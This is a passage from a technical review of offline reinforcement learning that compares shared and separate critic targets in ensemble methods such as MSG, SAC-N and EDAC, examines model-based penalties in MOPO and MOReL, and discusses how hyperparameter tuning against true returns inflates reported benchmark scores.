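How much critics disagree depends partly on their training targets. SAC-N, EDAC and REDQ train all critics towards one shared target, which already includes some pessimism. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue that this common practice is a mistake because it can raise the value estimates it is meant to lower. They give each critic its own target and apply pessimism only when using the estimates to train the policy.

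Suppose a familiar action gives no reward and leads to a state where the policy's next action is untested. Three critics estimate that next action's value as 8, 5 and 2, which gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.4. With separate targets and γ = 0.99, the critics learn values of about 7.9, 5.0 and 2.0 for the familiar action, so they still disagree. If they instead share a target based on the lower confidence bound, all three learn a value of 2.5.

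Either way, the lower confidence bound of the familiar action is 2.5. A shared target can therefore reflect uncertainty about the future, but through a lower value instead of disagreement. The two methods give different results once several uncertain estimates combine.

### The two procedures

Ghasemipour and colleagues compare the methods for a fixed policy. Both start with critics that have different random weights, and both repeat the middle two steps of this table many times:

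| Step | Separate targets | Shared target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | random weights for each critic | random weights for each critic |
| Compute the target for critic i | r + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′) | r + γ [ mean − standard deviation of all Qⱼ(s′, a′) ] |
| Fit the critics | each to its own target | all to the same target |
| Value an action | mean − standard deviation | mean − standard deviation |

### What Theorem 3.1 assumes

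The theorem describes critics that are infinitely wide neural networks. As a network gets wider, each weight changes less during training. At infinite width, the network behaves like a linear model whose features never change. All critics with the same architecture then generalise from the data in the same way and differ only in what they predicted before training.

A matrix C describes this generalisation. It has a row for each next state-action pair (s′, a′) and a column for each recorded pair (s, a). Each entry is the change in the estimate for the next pair if the target for the recorded pair rises by 1. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe this entry as a measure of similarity between the two pairs.

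If y lists the targets, critic i's estimates for the next pairs after a round of fitting are

C y + εᵢ.

The error εᵢ is the part of the critic's random initial predictions that training has not removed. It averages to zero across the ensemble.

### Theorem 3.1

Let r list the recorded rewards, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … be the backup matrix, which carries values back through all later steps. After many rounds, the lower confidence bounds for the next pairs are

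separate targets: B C r − √( E[ (B ε)² ] )

shared target: B C r − B √( E[ ε² ] ).

The squares and square roots apply to each entry separately. Both formulas begin with the value that the ensemble would learn without pessimism, and the rest is the penalty. The proof follows the errors through training:

1. With separate targets, each critic's error enters its own next target. Its accumulated error is εᵢ + γCεᵢ + γ²C²εᵢ + …, or Bεᵢ, and the penalty is the standard deviation of this total across critics.
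2. With a shared target, the critics differ only by εᵢ in every round, so their standard deviation stays at √(E[ε²]).
3. Each shared target subtracts this standard deviation, and later rounds carry the subtraction back to earlier steps. The total penalty is B √(E[ε²]).

With separate targets, each critic's error thus propagates along the trajectory before the spread is measured, while with a shared target the spread is measured at each step and then propagated. The shared-target penalty can become a bonus because B may contain negative numbers, but the separate-target penalty cannot, because a standard deviation is never negative.

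### How a penalty becomes a bonus

Negative entries arise when a model extrapolates. Suppose a critic fits a straight line through its targets for torques of 0.2 and 0.4. Its estimate for a torque of 0.8 is then three times the second target minus twice the first, so if pessimism lowers the first target by 1, the estimate rises by 2.

For a full example, take two transitions and let the discounted matrix γC have rows (0, −0.85) and (0, 0.5). Adding up its powers gives a backup matrix with rows (1, −1.7) and (0, 2). If the one-step standard deviation is 1 for both next pairs, the penalties are:

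| Next pair | Shared target | Separate targets, uncorrelated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 − 1.7 = −0.7 | √(1² + 1.7²) = 1.97 |
| Second | 2 | 2 |

With a shared target, the second pair has a penalty of 2. The first pair starts with a penalty of 1, but the second pair's penalty is added to it with a weight of −0.85, which subtracts 1.7. The result is a bonus of 0.7, so the pessimistic estimate is higher than it would be without pessimism. With separate targets, the first pair's penalty is 0.7 if the errors always move together and 2.7 if they always move in opposite directions.

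By the same theorem, a shared target can also become too pessimistic. If the weight of −0.85 were positive, the shared penalty for the first pair would be 2.7, while the separate penalty would still be 1.97. Whenever all the weights are zero or positive, the shared penalty is at least as large as the separate one, because the standard deviation of a sum of errors is never larger than the sum of their standard deviations.

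On long tasks, the penalty can be much larger with shared targets than with separate ones. Suppose each estimate depends only on the next step, with a weight of 0.99 after discounting, and the critics make new, independent errors of standard deviation 1 at every step. With shared targets, the penalty approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With separate targets, it approaches √(1/(1 − 0.99²)), or about 7, because positive and negative errors partly cancel within each critic.

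### Looking for the bonus in simulations

Ghasemipour and colleagues looked for bonuses in 1,000 simulated datasets, using linear critics and γ = 0.5. Each dataset contained 25 transitions with random states and actions of 30 dimensions each. They discarded the runs in which training could diverge. Of the remaining runs, 221 had a bonus for at least one next pair, so the rate among them was at least 22%.

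This shows that a bonus can arise without an elaborate construction, but not how often one occurs in practice. A model with 60 inputs and 25 data points has to extrapolate almost everywhere, and a run counted if even one pair in 25 received a bonus.

A second test used ordinary neural networks on a simpler problem. The state was a position between −1 and 1, and the policy always moved 0.1 to the right, towards a reward near the right end. The researchers removed all data from the middle third of the line. A good measure of uncertainty should be small to the right of this gap, because the policy never enters the gap from there, and large to the left.

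Separate targets produced this pattern. But shared targets also approximated the lower bound from separate targets well, whether they used the minimum or the mean minus two standard deviations, so the flaw in shared targets did no visible harm here.

The researchers also tested the wide-network assumption on this problem by widening the networks from 32 to 32,768 units. With the scaling that the theorem assumes, the critics' disagreement almost vanished as the networks grew, and the useful pattern disappeared. A different scaling, which lets even very wide networks learn new features from the data, preserved the pattern. The theorem therefore describes networks that measure uncertainty worse than the ones people use, and its relevance has to be tested on real tasks.

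### MSG

MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients) is the algorithm that Ghasemipour and colleagues built on separate targets. Each critic trains towards

yᵢ = r + γ Q′ᵢ(s′, a′),

where Q′ᵢ is the slowly updated copy of that critic alone. The policy then takes a step to increase

mean of Qⱼ(s, a) − k × standard deviation of Qⱼ(s, a),

with k set to 4 or 8 in the D4RL experiments. SAC-N's multiple is only about 3 even with 500 critics, but it also applies in every training target, whereas MSG subtracts its penalty only in the policy update.

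MSG can also add a data-support term, modelled on CQL, to each critic's loss:

α × ( average Qᵢ for the policy's actions − average Qᵢ for recorded actions ).

The term weighted by α, like CQL's own, applies whether or not the critics disagree. Setting α to zero leaves disagreement as the only source of pessimism.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the extra term can be necessary when the dataset is narrow, such as one with only expert demonstrations, or when small deviations can have large consequences, as on Hopper and Walker2d. If the data contain no poor actions, the critics cannot learn how much such actions reduce returns, and their disagreement becomes unreliable. Separate targets fix a problem in how uncertainty accumulates, but they cannot supply information missing from the dataset.

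### Where separate targets helped

The clearest gains came in AntMaze. The data for these maze tasks show the robot running along arbitrary paths, so the policy has to join pieces of different trajectories. It receives a reward only when it reaches the goal in the opposite corner. The best earlier method was IQL (implicit Q-learning), which avoids out-of-distribution actions by learning values only from recorded ones. These are the normalised scores, with CQL's taken from its original paper:

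| Dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| antmaze-umaze | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| antmaze-large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

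Adding critics helped most in the largest mazes. On antmaze-large-play, MSG achieved its score of 72.6 with α = 0, so penalizing disagreement was enough there without the data-support term. Smaller ensembles benefited more from that term and were more sensitive to hyperparameter settings.

To isolate the effect of the targets, Ghasemipour and colleagues changed two lines of MSG's code. As a shared target, one variant used the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the other used the minimum. Both failed completely on the medium and large mazes, with both 4 and 64 critics. Since so little else changed, this is strong evidence that the choice of target matters in AntMaze.

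The results on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d were less one-sided. With four critics, the shared minimum performed about as well as MSG, while the other shared target did worse than a single critic. With 64 critics, the shared minimum became significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance barely changed. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to the data, which they consider similar to demonstrations for imitation learning. The tests of shared targets used only two random seeds per setting.

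### Cheap ensembles with common layers

Training 64 separate networks is slow, so Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried three designs in which the critics have most of their weights in common. Speeds are training steps per second with 64 critics, relative to a single critic:

| Design | How the critics differ | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate networks | in all weights | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | in the last layer only | 0.88 |
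| MIMO | in the input and output layers | 0.61 |
| Batch ensemble | in small vectors that rescale each layer's inputs and outputs | 0.29 |

With four critics, batch ensembles were the best of the three compute-saving designs on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. In AntMaze, all three designs failed with most settings. Sharing layers may undo part of the benefit of separate targets, because updating one critic towards its target also changes the layers that the others use. The experiment does not test this explanation, and multi-head and MIMO networks also have far fewer weights.

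The rank-one network described earlier, which works much like a batch ensemble, used a shared minimum and matched EDAC on the three robots. This is compatible with these results, since the designs that use less compute failed on the harder maze tasks.

### Why SAC-N improves with more critics

An and colleagues found the opposite of the result on the 7 datasets. Under a shared minimum, SAC-N improved as they added critics. An older paper, *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), had also found mixed effects with much smaller ensembles. Four critics did slightly better than two, except on Hopper.

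One likely reason for the conflict is that the best number of critics depends on the robot. An and colleagues chose the number separately for each dataset, using ten critics on halfcheetah-medium-expert but 200 to 500 on Hopper. A fixed ensemble of 64 is probably too pessimistic for halfcheetah-medium-expert and not pessimistic enough for Hopper. *RORL* (2022), an offline method with ten critics, supports this explanation. Its ten critics were pessimistic enough on HalfCheetah, but Hopper and Walker2d needed an additional loss to lower the values of unfamiliar actions.

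The data-support term may also have contributed to the decline. CQL, which is already conservative, got worse with more critics too, and the shared-minimum version of MSG could include a similar term. But Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried α = 0, which removes the term, so it cannot easily explain the whole decline.

MSG also differs from SAC-N in starting training with 50,000 steps of imitation and in omitting the entropy bonus from its published formulas. An and colleagues used four seeds instead of two. None of these differences is obviously linked to the number of critics, but any of them could change how much pessimism a method needs.

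The shared lower confidence bound may have failed in the comparison with separate targets simply because its penalty was far too large. The two-line change suggests that both versions used the same multiples of the standard deviation, 4 or 8, but a shared target applies the multiple at every step. In the earlier example with independent errors at each step, a multiple of 4 gives a total penalty of about 28 with separate targets and 400 with a shared one.

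Subtracting a smaller multiple of the standard deviation may not be enough to make shared targets work on long tasks. Taking the minimum of four critics subtracts only about one standard deviation per step, but the total penalty in the same example is still about 100. A fairer test would adjust both versions to the same average penalty before comparing their returns.

### What later studies add

Later work on the standard robots supports An and colleagues. Nikulin and colleagues' large-batch version of SAC-N matched EDAC while using a shared minimum. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also used a shared minimum on these robots, with ten critics. Its algorithm, RO2O, scored 105.0 on hopper-medium and 103.3 on walker2d-medium, though it also trains the critics and the policy to respond smoothly to small changes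 in the state. A shared minimum does not generally ruin learning on these tasks, whatever the theorem allows in principle. In 2025, *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* still used the ensemble minimum in its targets.

In AntMaze, later evidence favours Ghasemipour and colleagues' separate targets. SAC-N and EDAC, which use shared targets, failed on these tasks in Tarasov and colleagues' tests. Wen and colleagues switched RO2O to separate targets for AntMaze, and with ten critics it scored 91.7 on antmaze-medium-diverse and 61.3 on antmaze-large-play. RO2O also imitated the recorded actions in AntMaze, so these scores do not measure the effect of the targets alone.

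Researchers disagree about why shared targets fail in AntMaze. Ghasemipour and colleagues emphasise that a shared target can make value estimates too high. Wen and colleagues believe it makes them too low, so that the policy avoids too many unfamiliar actions. The theorem allows both errors, and returns alone cannot distinguish them, because a policy misses the goal whether it favours overvalued actions or stays too close to familiar ones. Excessive pessimism is plausible because the reward in AntMaze is far away and a shared target subtracts a penalty at every step on the way. Comparing the critics' estimates with the returns that policies earn would show which error dominates.

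## Does the penalised value follow the true return?

D4RL scores measure the reward that a policy collects, not whether the critics or the dynamics model predicted it, so a penalty can raise scores without making any value estimate more accurate. Evidence about the predictions comes from a few studies that compared predicted with real returns, and from two experiments, one that removed the errors from the dynamics model and one that removed the correct rewards from the data.

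### Four claims about a value estimate

Discussions of penalised values often run together four claims:

- The estimate is close to the policy's true return.
- The estimate never exceeds the true return.
- Better policies get higher estimates.
- The policy with the highest estimate is good, even if the estimate is wrong.

The numbers in this table are invented. Three policies have true returns of 40, 60 and 80, and each row shows a different set of estimates for them:

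| Estimates | Close? | Never too high? | Right order? | Best policy chosen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42, 59, 81 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 35, 30, 20 | no | yes | no | no |
| 140, 160, 180 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 70, 20, 75 | no | no | no | yes |

The estimates 35, 30 and 20 are valid lower bounds, yet choosing the highest one selects the worst policy. This can happen when the best policy departs furthest from the data and so gets the largest penalty. A lower bound is informative only when it is high, since a bound of −1,000 guarantees almost nothing. Even accurate estimates can rank policies wrongly, because errors of 2 can reverse the order of two policies whose returns differ by 3.

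The theorems for MOPO and MOReL concern lower bounds, whereas benchmark scores test only whether the chosen policy is good. A paper can easily test one claim and draw a conclusion about another. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025), which does not use an ensemble method, compares each critic's predicted value at the start of an episode with the average return in the recorded data, −1.36, and concludes that CQL's conservative estimates match the environment best. But that return measures the policy that collected the data. If the learned policy is better, an accurate critic should predict a higher value and would do worse on this test.

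*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) ranks possible treatments with an ensemble whose members each have two value outputs. It averages each output across the ensemble, values a treatment at the lower of the two averages, and uses the gap between them as a sign of disagreement. The paper describes this gap as a ranking signal and says explicitly that it is not calibrated uncertainty or a probability of clinical safety.

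### Comparing predicted and real returns

Kidambi and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons by plotting each policy's return during MOReL training in both the pessimistic model, where unknown actions end the rollout, and the real environment. The predicted return rose steadily and stayed close to the real return, never substantially exceeding it.

The plot is more convincing than MOReL's theorem, whose error terms can be larger than the maximum possible return. For the policies that training produced, the predictions were close and almost never too high. The plot is weaker evidence that the predictions rank policies correctly, because those policies came one after another from the same training process. Predicted and real returns both rise as a robot learns to walk, so they would move together even if the model could not distinguish between two equally trained policies. Without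 the pessimistic model, the real return could fall after a few hundred updates. Kidambi and colleagues did not plot the predicted return for that version, so the size of its overestimate is unknown.

Recent work has looked for checks that do not require running the policy. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that value predictions can be informative but have the wrong scale. They call a value function v calibrated if

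v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) | v(s) ],

which means that, among all states with the same predicted value, the average training target equals that value.

Calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. Suppose half of all states give a reward of 0 at every step forever and the other half give 0.1. At γ = 0.99, their true values are 0 and 10. A critic that predicts 5 for every state is perfectly calibrated, because the average target is also 0.05 + 0.99 × 5 = 5, but its predictions don't distinguish good states from bad ones.

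Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the error in the values is at most

√C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error).

C measures how well the data cover the states that matter, and is at least 1. The refinement error is the error that remains after the best possible rescaling of the predictions. At γ = 0.99 the leading factor is at least 100, so a calibration error of 0.1 allows a value error of 10.

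They also rescaled fitted critics for 11 policies on a Hopper dataset. Calibration error fell by 21% to 23%, but the error in the policies' predicted returns fell by only about 2%. These critics were not ensembles, but the result adds to the doubts about UNIQ and AEA, which also check values against their own training targets.

The clearest recent comparison of ensemble estimates with true returns is the bus-holding experiment described earlier, in which the minimum of the ten critics' estimates was far too low and their mean was nearly right on average.

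### Replacing the learned model with the real dynamics

If MOPO's penalty works by correcting for model errors, the penalty needed should shrink as the model improves and reach zero when the model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

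With the true dynamics, there is no disagreement between models and no predicted uncertainty. The penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero, so the same result applies to any of these penalties when combined with short rollouts and SAC. The table gives normalised scores over six seeds. Its last two columns show RAVL, an alternative that Sims and colleagues developed:

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Any model penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
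| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
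| walker2d-medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Using a perfect model lowered the average score from 96.7 to 38.5. The policies barely worked on Walker2d, but two of the three HalfCheetah scores hardly changed.

Sims and colleagues also tested models between these extremes on walker2d-medium-expert by blending the learned model's predictions with the true ones. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they retuned its penalty weight.

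### States whose values nobody trains

This happens because MOPO and similar methods use short rollouts to limit model errors. Each simulated transition updates the critic's value for the current state using the critic's value for the next state. If rollouts can reach a state only on their last step, that state's value is used in training targets but is never directly updated.

Sims and colleagues illustrate this with four states, A to D. To make their picture concrete, suppose every rollout starts in A and lasts two steps. Some rollouts go from A to B to D, some go from A to B to C, and others go from A to C and then back to B:

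| State | Does training update its value? | Does a target use its value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes |
| C | yes, when a rollout gets there in one step | yes |
| D | no, because every rollout that gets there ends | yes |

D is an edge-of-reach state, which means that some policy can reach it in exactly k steps, where k is the rollout length, but no policy can reach it sooner. More rollouts do not help, because none can continue from D. Sims and colleagues call the result "bootstrapping from the void".

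Suppose the true value of D is 10, but the critic's untrained estimate is 50. If moving from B to D gives a reward of 1, the target for B is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 instead of 10.9. The error then spreads to A, and the policy learns to move towards D. More generally, Sims and colleagues prove that an error of ε at the end of a k-step rollout can add γᵏ⁻ᵗ ε to the estimate at step t. With five-step rollouts and γ = 0.99, 96% of the error reaches the estimate at step 1.

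The error can also compound. A neural network that raises its estimate for B will usually raise its estimate for a similar state such as D. If D's estimate stays 5% above B's and rewards are negligible, each round of updates multiplies both estimates by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 100 rounds they are 48 times as large.

Whether the penalised value follows the true return is closely related to the problem of out-of-distribution actions. A dynamics model can simulate the actions that a fixed dataset lacks, but short rollouts leave some states without any simulated actions.

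### Evidence that these states cause the failure

Sims and colleagues next trained policies in the learned model without a penalty. On walker2d-medium-expert, the Q-values grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step, but rewards in the model stayed below 10 and averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. On halfcheetah-medium and hopper-medium-replay, average rewards in the model were slightly lower than the true ones.

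The policy was therefore not exploiting falsely high reward predictions. Model errors could still contribute, because the model might wrongly predict a next state that the critic overrates. A simple experiment with exact dynamics isolates the cause better. The policy moved a point around a plane, starting inside a central square. The only difference from ordinary online learning was that rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of 30.

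Returns improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to aim for places it had never visited, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Its returns collapsed, and the final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge. The policy learned successfully when Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values for edge-of-reach states, a correction to only 0.4% of the states that came up in training.

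### Pessimism about values instead of the model

Correct values are not available in a real task, so RAVL (reach-aware value learning) uses critic disagreement to find the untrained states. It replaces the penalty on model uncertainty with SAC-N's shared target, which takes the minimum over all critics, and adds EDAC's diversity loss. In the two-dimensional world, disagreement was much higher for edge-of-reach states than for others, and RAVL did about as well as inserting the correct values.

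RAVL also kept its average score on the robots when the true dynamics replaced the learned model. The comparison slightly favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of its diversity loss for the true dynamics, while the other methods had no penalty left to tune. With a learned model, RAVL averaged 77.3 over 12 datasets, including the random ones, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC.

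The same minimum has a different effect in RAVL and EDAC. EDAC trains on recorded actions, so its critics tend to disagree whenever the policy takes other actions. RAVL trains mostly on actions from the current or recent policy, so its critics should disagree mainly about states at the end of rollouts. RAVL's policy is therefore freer to depart from the data, which may explain why RAVL scored 78.7 on halfcheetah-medium while EDAC scored 65.9.

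### Why MOPO worked and what remains of its theory

Sims and colleagues argue that MOPO's penalty helped by accident. Model uncertainty tends to rise away from the recorded data, where rollouts are also likely to end in untrained states. A penalty on uncertain transitions therefore steers the policy away from those states, whether or not the model's predictions are correct.

Their measurements support this only in part. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics was 0.49 on hopper-medium-replay, 0.43 on walker2d-medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah-medium. Even at 0.49, one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The strongest support is still the collapse under the true dynamics, which model error cannot explain.

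This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that penalties track model error fairly well, because a penalty can track model error and still raise returns for another reason. The same explanation could apply to Yu and colleagues' test, which used the true model error as the penalty. The learned model was probably least accurate far from the data, so its true error would also have discouraged the policy from approaching untrained states.

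MOPO's theorem still holds, because it compares returns over full-length rollouts in the model. If the model is perfect, the policy with the highest return in the model is also the best policy in the real environment. The experiment casts doubt on a different assumption, that SAC can find that policy from rollouts of a few steps. NEUBAY's success with long rollouts and no penalty fits this explanation.

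MOReL is a partial exception to this criticism. Sims and colleagues include it among the methods that fail, because its disagreement measure also becomes zero, but their experiment used SAC with short rollouts. MOReL's rollouts can last 400 steps or more, and at γ = 0.99 anything beyond step 400 is weighted by less than 2%, so untrained values at the end of a rollout could do little harm.

Model errors may also matter more in other tasks. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are highly accurate on the standard robots, so edge-of-reach states are the main problem there. When they applied RAVL to tasks that use camera images, they kept a penalty on model disagreement because it improved performance.

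### Good policies from wrong rewards

The best evidence that caution alone can produce good scores comes from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Misra and colleagues (2023). They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained five offline algorithms on the altered data and measured the policies' true returns.

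These are the normalised scores for ATAC, an algorithm that makes its critic pessimistic through adversarial training, averaged over ten seeds:

| Dataset | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
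| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards, including zero, than with the true ones. A critic trained on zero rewards has no information about how much reward an action brings, so its estimates cannot follow the true return, yet the policy was still good.

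Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". A pessimistic algorithm treats anything outside the data as very bad, so it favours policies that can stay within the data for a long time. Because a fall ends a Hopper episode, the longest recorded episodes are the ones in which the robot kept hopping. On average, the policy trained on zero rewards stayed up for almost the full 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the recorded episodes.

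Suppose all recorded rewards are zero and the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 for every step after the data run out. At γ = 0.99, following a recorded episode that ends after 200 steps has a value of about −13, while following one that lasts 1,000 steps has a value of about −0.004. The algorithm therefore prefers the longer episode, although it has no information about the task.

This works only if a fall counts as leaving the data, so Li and colleagues removed from the altered Hopper and Walker2d datasets the transitions in which the robot falls. Removing them does not explain ATAC's result on hopper-medium, where it scored 88.1 with the true rewards and the same transitions removed. Li and colleagues also used the true score to choose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward type, so the true reward still influenced the results somewhat.

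Imitation does not have this long-term preference. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues collected 400 identical episodes that ended in lava and 100 that reached the goal. Imitation copied the more common route into the lava, while a pessimistic algorithm reached the goal whether it was given the true rewards or any of the three wrong ones.

### What the proofs say about MOPO and MOReL

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the labelled reward without leaving the states and actions in the data. If every solution to that problem also has a high true return, the reward labels hardly matter.

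They extend this result to variants of MOPO and MOReL, though they did not run either algorithm. In the MOReL variant, a state-action pair counts as known only if all models that fit the data nearly agree about its reward and next state. But changing such a model's reward for an unrecorded pair does not make the model fit the data any worse. The original and altered models then disagree about that pair, so the variant treats every unrecorded pair as unknown.

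Li and colleagues only outline the argument for MOPO, and their variant needs a penalty comparable to the largest possible return for everything outside the data. MOPO's actual penalty is not guaranteed to be that large. The networks in both real algorithms can also generalise to unrecorded actions, which the MOReL variant rules out. The proofs therefore show that extreme caution can produce good behaviour from wrong rewards, but they don't show that MOPO and MOReL achieved their scores this way.

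### Which scores caution can explain

Defenders of uncertainty penalties can reply that the survival instinct succeeds only on suitable datasets, and Li and colleagues' results support this. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length does not indicate quality. On halfcheetah-medium, none of the five algorithms scored above 43.5 with a wrong reward, which is about what imitation scores. On the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, which contain many ways to stay within the data, the true rewards generally produced better policies than wrong ones.

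The algorithm matters as well. CQL, which also lowers its critics' values, scored 81.4 on walker2d-medium with the true rewards but no more than 14.5 with any of the wrong ones. So lowering the values of unfamiliar actions is not always enough to score well with wrong rewards, even when long episodes tend to be good.

SAC-N's score of 100.3 on hopper-medium is weak evidence that its values follow the true return, since ATAC scored 94.0 there with zero rewards. SAC-N's 67.5 on halfcheetah-medium is 24 points above the best result with a wrong reward, which is much harder to explain by caution alone. SAC-N's critics therefore probably contained useful information about which unfamiliar actions were better.

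Caution may explain much more of MOReL's performance on the three medium datasets, where its scores are close to those of ATAC trained with zero rewards. MOReL scored 95.4 on Hopper, 77.8 on Walker2d and 42.1 on HalfCheetah, while ATAC scored 94.0, 76.6 and 43.1. The match could be a coincidence, and Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on an earlier version of the datasets. On hopper-medium-replay, MOReL scored 93.6, well above ATAC's best result of 77.2 with a wrong reward, so caution explains less of MOReL's score there.

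Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true ones, to separate the benefit of maximising return from the benefit of staying within the data. Their experiments did not include SAC-N, EDAC, MOPO or MOReL.

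## How much the reported gains depend on tuning against the true return

Most published scores for ensemble methods come from policies that their developers tuned by running them in the real environment. If they chose the number of critics or the penalty weight this way, part of the score is due to tuning against the true return rather than to the ensemble.

Suppose a developer trains four policies with different penalty weights, and their true returns are 20, 45, 90 and 60. Picking a weight at random would give about 54 on average. The developer runs all four policies and reports only the best return, 90. The penalty helped produce that policy, but the extra 36 points came from knowing which weight to use, and a good measure of uncertainty should help determine that.

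Noise can also inflate the published score. If four settings are equally good, single runs vary with a standard deviation of 20, and the developer averages three runs of each, the best of the four averages will be about 12 points too high. That much variation is realistic, since MOPO's standard deviation on walker2d-medium was 19.3.

### What the developers had to choose

The papers' appendices list these settings for the D4RL robots, and AntMaze for the values that MSG used:

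| Method | Setting | Values tried | Values used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-N | number of critics | 5 to 1,000 | 10 on HalfCheetah, 20 or 100 on Walker2d, 200 or 500 on Hopper |
| EDAC | number of critics | 10, 20, 50 | 10 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, 50 on Hopper |
| EDAC | diversity weight η | 0, 1, 5 | 0, 1 or 5 |
| MSG | multiple of the standard deviation | 4, 8 | 4 or 8 |
| MSG | data-support weight α | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 |
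| MOPO | penalty weight λ | mostly 1 and 5 | 0.5 to 5 |
| MOPO | rollout length | 1, 5 | 1 or 5 |
| MOReL | disagreement threshold | from the dataset's average up to its maximum | differs by dataset |
| MOReL | HALT penalty | 30, 50, 100 or 200 below the lowest recorded reward | 50 on Hopper |

The range of settings is wider than the table shows. For the robotic hand, An and colleagues used diversity weights from 10 on pen-cloned to 1,000 on pen-human. On Hopper, SAC-N needed five critics or fewer for the replay datasets but 500 for hopper-medium. Going from five critics to 500 increases the penalty only from about 1.2 to 3.0 standard deviations.

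Kidambi and colleagues say they set MOReL's hyperparameters by running policies in the real environment. They also advise users to increase the pessimism if the model's predicted return is well above the true one, which requires measuring the true return. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried eight settings of MSG on each AntMaze dataset, with five seeds per setting and 100 test episodes per run, for a total of 4,000 real episodes per dataset. They tried the same number of settings for the competing methods they ran, so the comparison was fair even though the tuning budget was large.

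Methods can also use information from the real environment in other ways. Jackson and colleagues point out that earlier model-based methods used the real environment's rule for when an episode ends, so the model did not have to learn when Hopper has fallen. Policies can also get worse late in training, as SAC-N's did on hopper-medium, and one could tell when to stop only by running real episodes.

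### How much a wrong setting costs

An and colleagues published enough results to estimate this for EDAC on Hopper. They kept 50 critics and varied only the diversity weight. Averaging their scores over Hopper's six datasets gives:

| Diversity weight η | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 48.1 |
| 0.5 | 88.5 |
| 1 | 89.3 |
| 2 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 70.7 |
| Best weight for each dataset | 92.6 |

Tuning the weight separately for each dataset adds only about three points over a fixed weight of 1, which is good evidence that EDAC's results on Hopper do not depend on fine adjustment. But a user still has to know that the weight should be near 1, and could not infer this from pen-human, where a weight of 1,000 worked. The number of critics was also already suited to Hopper.

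### What better tuning did for MOPO

MOPO depends far more on its settings. Lu and colleagues reran it with the original settings on 12 D4RL datasets, where it averaged 34.2, and then changed the settings in three ways:

| Version | Average score | Gain over MOPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MOPO, original settings | 34.2 | |
| One setting for every dataset | 49.0 | 43% |
| Better of two settings for each dataset | 57.8 | 69% |
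| Bayesian optimisation for each dataset | 65.2 | 91% |

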